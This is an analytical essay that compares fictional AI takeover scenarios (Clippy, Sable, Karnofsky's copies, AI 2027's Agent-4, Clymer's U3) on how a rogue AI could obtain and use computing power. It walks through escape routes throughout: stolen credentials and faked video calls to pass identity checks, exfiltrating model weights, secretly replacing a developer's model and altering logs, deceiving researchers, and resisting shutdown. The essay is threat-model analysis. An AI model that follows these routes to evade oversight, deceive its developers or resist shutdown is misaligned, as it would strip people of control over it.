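Most of the market consists of privately negotiated contracts for six months or more. Large suppliers usually want at least a year, with about a quarter of the money in advance. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, a one-year contract for one H100 costs about $20,600, so Clippy's $500 million would pay for 24,000 of them. If Clippy paid only the advance and ignored the later bills, it could sign for about 97,000, provided suppliers had that many available, which is still 250 times fewer than 25 million.

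By the end of 2026, the rental market had loosened. The price of multi-year rentals of some advanced Nvidia chips fell 30–40% within a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in The Information. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said large clusters for training were still getting more expensive. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups had committed to more computing power than they could use.

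An escaped AI would have an easier time in that market, especially since Clippy also buys from resellers and through human go-betweens. If 1% of the 48 million H100-equivalents were available for immediate rental, Clippy could rent 480,000 for $1.35 million an hour. If 5% were available, it could rent 2.4 million for $6.8 million an hour. Either amount would make it one of the largest users of AI compute in the world.

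The shortage would also make Clippy's money last longer. With 5% of the world's machines, $500 million would last three days, and with 1% it would last 15. Clippy would get the same total computing as in the original ten hours, but more slowly. The story would still work if Clippy could stay hidden for two weeks while running half a million GPUs on stolen money.

#### Identity checks and account limits

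Branwen deserves credit for including identity checks and account limits at all. Under the limits, a customer can't just order a million dollars' worth of compute and may have to talk to a sales representative first.

Clippy passes the identity checks with stolen credentials and the video calls with computer-generated faces. The calls take place on a Saturday and apparently all succeed. Nobody suspects anything because so much business already happens remotely.

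Some of these calls would probably fail, but Clippy has many accounts, and each refusal would waste only one call. The size of the orders is a bigger problem. To rent 25 million GPUs through 1,000 accounts, Clippy would need 25,000 on each. AI laboratories book clusters of about that size on four- or five-year contracts and help design them. With 100,000 accounts, it would need only 250 GPUs on each, but that is still four times the number SemiAnalysis had difficulty finding. A sales representative persuaded by a convincing face could raise an account's limit but could not supply GPUs that another customer is using.

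Clippy also couldn't avoid the biggest sellers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a buyer that wants more than the remaining 29% has to get some from at least one of them. Any of the five could notice that many new customers had used up its spare capacity in a weekend.

The law also gives sellers a reason to ask who is buying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also applies if only the customer's ultimate parent company is based there, so a data center that receives a large order from an unknown firm needs to find out who owns the firm.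 财联社 reports that new US export controls were one cause of the sudden surplus of chips. Those controls may also have made the chips harder to rent anonymously.

Branwen's world seems to be even stricter. Under a fictional treaty, companies must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days and give a month's notice. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or a million billion operations, per second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed, 25 million of them would reach the threshold in about three minutes. Branwen says Clippy far exceeds this limit, but the cloud companies do not connect their unusual sales with the attack until Wednesday. The treaty appears to depend on companies declaring their own projects, so it would not stop a customer who lies.

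In the story, therefore, the checks on Clippy are a more serious obstacle than the supply of machines. Once Clippy gets past every person who could refuse it, the machines it needs are available.

### Sable's 2,000 GPUs

The scenario by Yudkowsky and Soares requires far less hardware. The AI, Sable, spends its first night on 200,000 GPUs in a 16-hour test on mathematical problems. Sable's developer, Galvanic, later releases it to corporate customers. The customers' copies begin to coordinate secretly, steal the eight-terabyte file that contains the model, and set up another copy that nobody monitors.

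According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable gets 2,000 GPUs for this copy through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from existing server farms. The book leaves the method vague to convey how many options an escaped AI would have, as its website explains.

At $2 an hour each, 2,000 GPUs cost $4,000 an hour, or $35 million a year. Clippy spends that much in 42 minutes. To pay for a year, Sable would need to steal only about 2% of what the Bybit hackers took. Sable might have struggled to rent so many GPUs at once in the shortage of early 2026, but diverted capacity does not go through the rental market, because somebody else has already passed the identity check and signed the contract.

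Cutting Sable from 200,000 GPUs to 2,000 would still make its thinking 100 times slower. AI in Context quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares calculate how much Sable thinks on its first night. Each GPU produces 100 "vectors" per second, where a vector is a list of 16,384 numbers that functions like a word in Sable's reasoning. Over 16 hours, 200,000 GPUs produce more than a trillion vectors. On 2,000 GPUs, the same amount of thinking takes 1,600 hours, or 67 days.

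Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because they think even the reduced amount is a lot. They calculate that if a vector is worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need 14,000 years to think a trillion vectors. By the same measure, 2,000 GPUs do nearly 250 years of human thinking every day. That is plenty for planning crimes and coordinating other copies. The calculation doesn't measure the quality of the thinking, which in the book is not good enough for Sable to redesign itself safely.

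Sable can also use much more compute than those 2,000 GPUs. The copies Galvanic sold keep running on customers' networks, at the customers' expense. Sable then breaks into Galvanic and replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model the company is about to release, with a version of its own design, which the public also pays to run. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini earn money as remote freelancers, run scams and make friends with lonely people. Later, Sable engineers a pandemic, and people devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini because it can design treatments.

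Sable therefore ends up controlling more hardware than Clippy ever tries to rent, and it buys almost none of it. The accounts belong to real customers and the payments are genuine, so Sable faces no account limits and sellers have no reason to freeze its payments. It also avoids the GPU shortage, because its users have already found the machines they need.

This means the book's plot hardly depends on buying compute but depends heavily on the break-in. Sable has to replace Galvanic's product, alter the logs to hide the change, and rely on nobody noticing before or after the release that Sable-mini is not the model Galvanic trained. If Galvanic caught the switch, Sable would lose its main route to the public and its developer would know that something was wrong. Sable could not simply move on to another company, as Clippy can when it fails at one cloud provider.

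With Sable's 2,000 GPUs, Clippy would need 14 years to find the Linux flaw, if its search really took 25 million GPUs ten hours. Branwen does write that Clippy has more compute than it needs, and a luckier or better-directed search might need far less. AI systems and human researchers already find serious flaws with much less. But if Clippy could find the flaw with so little compute, it would have no reason to steal cryptocurrency and rent the world's GPUs.

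## Turning computing power into greater capability

Running an AI on more GPUs leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with a modest amount of further training. Training a successor from scratch takes far more computing power. It is also hampered most when the GPUs are scattered across the internet, because they all have to work on the same model.

The scenarios differ in which of these uses of computing power they need. Karnofsky's AIs only have to run, and they do so on the hardware that trained them. Prometheus redesigns itself, but on its company's own cluster. Sable uses its 2,000 GPUs mainly to run, although its substitute for Sable-mini must have taken at least some training. Clippy needs the most. Its search for a Linux flaw only requires it to run, but Branwen, in an exchange with a critic, assumes that it also trains a big model at least once. Bostrom's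 AI spends money on hardware, but he does not say what it uses the hardware for.

### Why scattered GPUs are worth less

A model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Running a model commonly takes two bytes of memory per parameter. Standard training takes 16, because the machines also store a pending correction for each parameter and a record of past corrections. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) calculates that training a model with 535 billion parameters takes almost 8 TiB, while a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 185 GiB. Training would therefore need at least 44 B200s just to store this data, and running the model would need six. On consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each, training would need about 360 cards and running the model about 45.

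By the same reasoning, Sable's eight-terabyte file would fill 100 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each, so its 2,000 GPUs could hold only 20 complete copies.

Training also creates heavy network traffic. At each step, the machines process a batch of text and calculate a small correction to every parameter. If each machine has a copy of the model and a share of the batch, they must average their corrections before the next step, and the corrections take up about as much space as the model. Servers in a data center exchange tens of gigabytes per second. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second, which is thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this speed to DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each step would take eight days, and the full 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

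The machines can instead each hold some of the model's layers. Each machine then needs less memory, but must pass its results to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe an 8.6-billion-parameter model that would require sending 671 megabits at every handover for one passage of text. Without compression, each handover would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection.

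Higher bandwidth does not fix latency, the time even a tiny message takes to arrive. Latency is a few microseconds inside a data center and tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. It can slow down even a model that is running rather than being trained, because the model has to finish one word before it starts the next. If a model is split across seven machines and each handover takes 50 milliseconds, a word takes at least 350 milliseconds, which is fewer than three words a second. The machines can work on many texts at once, so their total output may stay high, but each text is still written slowly. Each copy of Sable would therefore run faster if the 100 GPUs holding it were in the same building.

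Finally, machines fail, and because standard training runs all the chips in lockstep, one broken chip stops the rest. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates larger clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds, and a standard system does useful work only 27% of the time. A system that can drop the failed chips and continue does so 58% of the time. If the chips form eight groups that train separately and merge their results in the background, the figure rises to 88%.

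At that failure rate, Clippy's 25 million GPUs would lose one every 1.3 seconds, even if none of their owners switched anything off.

### The dispute under Branwen's story

In the comments under the story, an anonymous cryptography researcher who had written code for a supercomputer called it absurd that Clippy could spread over a network of cloud computers and come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance. Branwen replied that crowdsourced training had reduced efficiency by more like a factor of 5 for small models. Clippy's 25 million GPUs would do the work of 5 million by Branwen's figure and at most 250 by the commenter's.

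The commenter reached 100,000 in two ways. One was a rule of thumb that custom-built chips run highly parallel computations, such as bitcoin mining, about 100,000 times faster than GPUs. Branwen answered that GPUs and Google's TPUs already are the specialized chips for neural networks, and that nobody would train on ordinary Nvidia hardware if something 10,000 times better existed. This refutes the objection for the GPUs that Clippy rents, but not for the billion devices it hijacks, most of which would have no such chip.

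The other argument was about latency. A supercomputer's network can pass on a message in under 100 nanoseconds, while a message between clouds takes tens of milliseconds. The ratio is correct, but it compares two messages rather than two training runs. If machines compute for a time *C* and then wait for a time *W*, they take

(*C* + *W*) / *C*

times as long as they would without waiting. With a wait of 20 milliseconds, that is 21 if they compute for one millisecond at a time, 2 if they compute for 20 milliseconds, and almost exactly 1 if they compute for 20 minutes. The commenter did not say how often Clippy's machines would have to exchange messages, so the factor of 100,000 does not follow.

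Branwen didn't give a figure for this either, but gave examples in which the machines rarely need to communicate. Clippy learns by trial and error, and most of the computing goes into practice attempts that each machine can make alone. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained a program to play Go, worked this way. Branwen pointed out that the project could not have finished even a few days' worth of training if it had been more than 10,000 times slower.

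Some of Branwen's other evidence doesn't address the objection. ZeRO and PatrickStar are programs that spread a large model over many GPUs and can keep them almost 50% busy, but they do so within a cluster, where connections are fast. The factor of 5 comes from ALBERT, a small language model, and may not hold for a large one.

Branwen also argued that an AI with stolen compute can be wasteful with it. The waste would cost Clippy no money, but it would take time. A tenfold loss would stretch ten hours of computing to more than four days, and Clippy is in a hurry. Branwen finally suggested that Clippy could seize a supercomputer if scattered machines were not good enough. That would work, but the plot would then depend on one successful break-in, as Yudkowsky and Soares's plot does.

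### Training over the internet in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that Branwen's factor of 5 was much closer to the truth than 100,000. Many of them build on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which cuts the traffic between them up to 500-fold. Newer methods also round off the changes, send only the largest ones, or send them in the background while the chips keep computing.

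Covenant-72B was the largest completed training run over the internet that its developers knew of in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants who did not have to know or trust one another trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, each supplying at least eight B200 chips. They alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging results, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, was 82%.

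Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. But the text and training methods differed, and LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so the comparison does not prove that training over the internet doesn't reduce capability. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

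Avraham and colleagues tested much weaker machines. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. About 61 machines took part at any one time, and each stayed for three or four days on average. The network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

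That figure understates the loss in some ways. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines, which supplied about 30% of the network's computing power. It compared the model's progress only with a run that used the same compression, so the comparison does not measure how much the compression itself reduced that progress. Even with Pluralis's machines included, the network's top speed equaled that of about 40 H100s, or about 25 at 63% efficiency.

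The table compares these runs with conventional ones. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Marin, an open research project, has a 535-billion-parameter model that uses only 23 billion parameters for each token (Hall 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs of 2025 used a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which implies up to 6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4.

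| Model | Where it was trained | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's model | Internet | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin | Cluster | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | Cluster | Not public | Up to 6 × 10²⁶ |

Companies have since built bigger clusters. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a gigawatt-scale one at Meta called Prometheus, the same name as Tegmark's AI. Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, about 6,000 times as many as Covenant-72B took.

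Most of this gap comes from a shortage of volunteers with GPUs. Epoch AI thinks training at the frontier over the internet is probably feasible, but the groups attempting it are unlikely to collect enough compute this decade. The compute used in their runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Clippy does not have to recruit volunteers, so this evidence supports Branwen's view that scattered GPUs can train a large model, but it does not explain how Clippy would get them.

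#### What Clippy and Sable could train

Clippy's rented GPUs would be easier to use than Pluralis's network because they sit in professional data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a company that links several of its own sites and a community that trains over the internet. Clippy's rentals resemble the company's sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reported that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

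However, training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI notes that getting the same result with eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute as with one. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, training at 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as at one. This is a crude extrapolation, and methods are improving. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each machine sends smaller updates to more partners, which limits the decline in quality as the number of model copies grows.

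Clippy's second theft brings in $500 million, enough for 250 million hours on an H100 at $2 an hour. At 30% of their top speed, the chips would perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a little under half the number used to train Grok 4. A sixfold loss would reduce that to the equivalent of 4.5 × 10²⁵, enough for Clippy to train a strong model, though not one as large as the best of 2025. With the commenter's 100,000-fold loss, Clippy would get less than a tenth of the compute that Pluralis used.

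Time is harder for Clippy to find. Each training step depends on the one before, so doubling the number of GPUs does not always halve the time. To complete DeepSeek v3's 235,000 steps in ten hours, Clippy would have to finish one every 0.15 seconds. Sites that combined their changes every 500 steps would have 77 seconds between exchanges. For a model as big as DeepSeek v3, each site would have to send 35 gigabits per second even if it rounded every number to four bits. Branwen suggests taking fewer, larger steps, and making the training task harder so that the larger steps still help. If Clippy instead rented 480,000 GPUs for 15 days, it would have a much more manageable 5.5 seconds per step.

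The billion hijacked devices would contribute little to training. Pluralis admitted only machines with at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, and few phones or home routers come close to meeting those requirements. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) presents a method that reduces the memory each machine needs, but its demonstration still used GPUs with 48 GB each to train a model of just 2 billion parameters.

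Even if all 2,000 of Sable's GPUs were H100s in one building, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 32 years. A run the size of Covenant-72B's would take nine days, but the resulting model would be no use to Sable, which is already far more capable.

Fine-tuning is much more realistic for both of them. Branwen suggests freezing most of a model's layers and training only the rest, which saves memory and traffic. Trial-and-error training also suits scattered machines, because they can make attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a smaller group computes the updates. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, much as an escaped AI would start from itself. More than 800 machines made the attempts, and together they supplied four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

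### Algorithms that need less compute

An AI that found a much better way to learn would need to buy or steal fewer GPUs. A tenfold improvement in its algorithms would more than make up for the sixfold loss from using scattered machines.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a strong version of this argument in his 2025 essays "Foom & Doom". He does not think today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The human brain learns languages, science and business from one lifetime of experience, on about 20 watts of power, so some algorithm must be able to do this. Byrnes expects researchers to find a similar algorithm eventually, and he thinks a single chip running it might match a person, including in the ability to keep learning.

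If Byrnes is right that a single GPU can hold a complete mind, it hardly matters that Sable's GPUs are scattered. Its 2,000 GPUs would amount to 2,000 people who never sleep.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that early versions of a technology are usually inefficient, so the first AI systems able to transform the world would need a lot of compute, and the single-chip version would come later. The commenter agreed that nobody could control a world in which superintelligence ran on personal computers, but thought the outcome would already be settled by then. In that case, compute would still limit a rogue AI during the period that matters. Byrnes, however, expects the efficient algorithm to arrive in a world not very different from today's.

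Another objection is that finding better algorithms requires large experiments. Many ideas help a small model but stop working in a bigger one, so researchers test them at increasing sizes. Hall reports that a new design at Marin should in theory have trained 6.7 times as fast as the team's older one, but was only 3.6 times as fast on the chips they used. The test used about 10²³ operations, more than it took to train INTELLECT-1.

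However, 2,000 H100s could run a test of that size in two days, or nearly 200 such tests in a year. Small tests can also replace some large ones. Hall says Marin's models, which used at most 10²³ operations, let the team predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. But those predictions concern a method the team already had, and a new method might behave differently at scale. Sable could therefore do a great deal of research in three years, while Clippy, with only a week, would have to guess well or rely on theory.

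The objection also applies much more strongly to improvements to today's models than to Byrnes's algorithm. If a mind fits on one chip, so does a full-size experiment, and Sable could run 2,000 such experiments at once. Nobody has found such an algorithm, so an escaped AI could not count on it. If the AI did need large experiments, they would be much easier to run inside a company that already had the GPUs.

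## Scenarios in which the AI stays inside a company or state

An AI that stays with its developer does not have to earn, steal or rent computing power. Investors and customers pay for the GPUs, and the company runs the AI on them because it wants the results. Karnofsky, Clymer and *AI 2027* all describe this kind of scenario. The AIs in these scenarios skip the conversion steps that are hardest for Clippy and Sable, but they depend on people who could switch them off or stop paying for more machines.

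### Karnofsky's 300 million copies

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. He supposes that an AI able to do any remote job arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that trained it could then run it for

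10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or 317 million years. The developer could use this to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 317 million copies. If it took 100 days, the machines must be faster, and they could run nearly 1.2 billion.

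The result is also sensitive to both inputs. If the developer had a tenth of the computing power and each copy needed ten times as much, there would be only 3 million copies. Karnofsky thinks his inputs are cautious, because Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies, though at a later date.

Today's training runs are much smaller than the one he imagines. The table applies his running cost to two of the real hardware figures given earlier and to Agent-1, an early AI from the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

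| Training run | Operations | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Up to 6 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |
| The largest run possible at a gigawatt site | 3 × 10²⁷ | 950,000 |
| Agent-1 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 million |
| Karnofsky's AI | 10³⁰ | 317 million |

Performing 10³⁰ operations in a year would take 106 million H100s running at 30% of their top speed. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost about $1.9 trillion. Kokotajlo's team projected that the whole world would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, so Karnofsky's developer needs slightly more than that for itself. His AI does not have to acquire this compute, but only because people have spent the years before 2036 building it.

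Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent hardware for more copies, and could also find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which might quickly produce a population of billions. He gives no rate for either process.

He also considers a world in which cautious developers run very few copies. In that world, a single AI could break into some servers, recruit a few human allies and start making money. Its resources would compound as they do in the stories about escaped AIs, with the same frictions.

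#### Finding work for them

Hundreds of millions of new AI workers would be hard to employ. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one, and somebody would have to divide up the work and prevent duplication. Many inventions earn nothing until a company has built a prototype, tested it, obtained approval and found buyers. A rival might have a similar AI within a year or two, and until then the rival would probably lobby regulators to hold the leader back.

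Some of these objections have good replies. Computer research divides into separate tasks more easily than most work, and some copies of the AI could manage the others. The company could also borrow against inventions it had not yet started to sell, which would remove much of the delay between having an idea and having the money for GPUs.

The objection weakens Karnofsky's account of economic growth more than his account of takeover. To take over, his AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters" rather than 300 million useful jobs. This is property where they can run servers and build things without anyone shutting them down. They need it because most of their servers are in a few known locations, which people could shut down or attack. Human allies might buy the property for them, or the AIs might use the company's own servers and disguise their activity as ordinary work. A smaller population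 of AIs could also look for a headquarters, though with fewer copies to hide or defend.

### What more copies add to research

*AI 2027* quantifies the problem of using so many workers. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, takes in $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute alone, so it relies on investors. It concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed.

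In *AI 2027*, AI labor equivalent to 1.5 million top programmers speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research only fourfold, meaning the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in four weeks without it. Kokotajlo and his coauthors attribute the limited speedup to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from extra coding.

| Date in the story | AI | Copies | Speedup of algorithmic research |
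|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not given | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Not given | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 |

In the story, better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress, and more compute accounts for the rest. In June 2027, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but compute grows at its usual speed. Overall progress is therefore about five times as fast as normal, the average of 10 and 1.

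By September, each copy of Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. The 300,000 copies do as much work as 15 million equally skilled researchers would at human speed. OpenBrain had about 3,000 people in early 2026, so its research staff has in effect grown at least 5,000-fold. Its research is only 50 times as fast, because the copies have plenty of ideas but not enough GPUs to test them.

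In June, OpenBrain's 250,000 copies of Agent-3 use 6% of its compute, while experiments take 25%. If OpenBrain gave all its compute to Agent-3, it could run about 4.2 million copies. At 30 times human speed, they would do the work of 125 million people, which is not far from Karnofsky's figure. The two scenarios therefore differ more in how much the extra workers would achieve than in how many workers an AI company could have.

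The speedups are guesses about AIs that do not exist. Kokotajlo and his coauthors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. But they include friction in the step from compute to capability, where Bostrom and Branwen include very little.

*AI 2027* also describes how having less hardware slows AI progress. China steals Agent-2 and gives it to DeepCent, its leading AI company. In August 2027, DeepCent has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute, even though it has government support and the stolen model. Sable's 2,000 GPUs are a tiny fraction of what DeepCent has.

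### Escape as a last resort

In AI 2027, Agent-4 secretly has different goals from its developer, OpenBrain, but it does not try to leave. It expects OpenBrain to trust it with more and more work, including the design of its successor. Researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives still lets it keep working, and it designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute without having bought or stolen any GPUs. It later uses its position to direct the construction of factories and robots.

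Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) follows a similar order of events. Its AI, U3, automates research at the company that trained it, becomes superintelligent there and takes covert control of the company's infrastructure. It also spreads copies of itself beyond the company's reach, to rival nations and independent rogue networks. U3 does not rely on these copies to become superintelligent, so a shortage of compute among them would not delay it. They would still need enough compute to carry out their part of the plan, including work at U3's hidden industrial bases.

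*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) considers what would happen if an AI had to leave its company. It is a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 realizes that OpenBrain may shut it down, but keeps escape as a "final backstop". On its own, it would have little compute, no powerful allies, and no excuse if it were caught.

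Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it. DeepCent already has an AI, Deep-1, that runs most of the company and has goals of its own. Deep-1 agrees to cooperate, and the two set up hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves on DeepCent's machines. The arrangement lasts only a few weeks. Agent-4 copies itself to some cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers before DeepCent, worried about sabotage, freezes it.

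Agent-4 publishes its model file so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. It doesn't try to build a fortune. The United States then offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let inspectors search their large data centers for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously.

By this time Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have influence over weapons in several countries, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They also expect to fall behind Elara-3, the AI at Elaris Labs, which has far more American compute for improving itself and will soon be much more capable. They therefore make a deal with Elara-3 that gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth alone.

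Agent-4 starts with superhuman skill at hacking and research, but it loses its best chance of taking over because it is short of compute. The AI Futures Project treats the deal as one plausible ending rather than a prediction. In its commentary, Kokotajlo calls the sequence of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, and says the United States might have kept racing and won.

### Permission, money and machines

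An AI that stays inside a company faces a few large chokepoints instead of many small ones. The escaped AI Clippy can try another cloud provider if one turns it away. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so two members could have reversed the decision by switching their votes. In the story's alternative ending, the committee decides to stop using Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

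Kokotajlo now regards that ending as flawed, because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when it would probably have found some way to resist. The criticism is fair, but an AI that resists openly loses the trust that gave it access to the machines. In the competing-AIs scenario, Agent-4 resists and still ends up with much less compute than it had at OpenBrain.

Governments can transfer compute between companies as well as switch it off. In *AI 2027*, American officials draw up a plan to take data centers from OpenBrain's competitors under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In the later scenario, the president uses the same law to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris Labs. An AI could hardly steal as much compute as one such order would give it or take from it.

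The need for investors rarely makes the fictional companies more cautious, because those that slow down expect to lose funding to their rivals. In the competing-AIs scenario, executives argue for releasing new models early to pay for power and data centers. NeuroMorph releases one that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The company withdraws the model, and the government tightens its supervision. Raising money thus increases the AI's exposure, much as selling films did for Tegmark's Omega Team.

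Money also cannot make chips arrive immediately. Even if the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, a thousandfold increase will take more than six years. Prometheus, growing at its original rate, would need 80 hours to increase its money by that much. OpenBrain can tolerate the slower pace because it already owns a fifth of the world's AI compute, but it cannot speed up the growth much through ingenuity. More than 80% of American AI chips in *AI 2027* still come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

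Construction causes a similar delay in the later scenario. The AIs agree to enforce their deal with new chips that can run only one program, but even they estimate that making enough chips will take nearly a year. In the meantime, governments must shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute.

### How the story compares with 2026

Kokotajlo and his coauthors published their figures for OpenBrain in April 2025, and the financial ones look reasonable so far. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion that year.

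The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, also grew, by 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

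If a company started 2026 at $10 billion and grew steadily at that rate, it would take in about $39 billion over the year, or about $25 billion with fivefold growth. OpenBrain's $35 billion falls between the two. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's growth to slow soon and uses five- to sevenfold growth in its forecasts.

In 2025, the supply of compute tripled and revenue grew even faster. This fits *AI 2027*, in which a company can get money more easily than compute. It also suggests that investors have had less reason to lose patience than a skeptic might have expected.

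#### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute and staffing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

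These figures measure overall progress, while the speedups in *AI 2027* apply only to algorithms, so comparing them requires a rough conversion. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Under the story's assumption that algorithms account for half of progress, algorithmic research must be 2.6 times as fast. In the story, Agent-1 eventually makes algorithmic research 2 times as fast, and Agent-2 makes it 3 times as fast in January 2027, so Anthropic would be roughly on schedule. If overall progress is actually 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives an algorithmic speedup of 1.6, which is close to OpenBrain's in early 2026.

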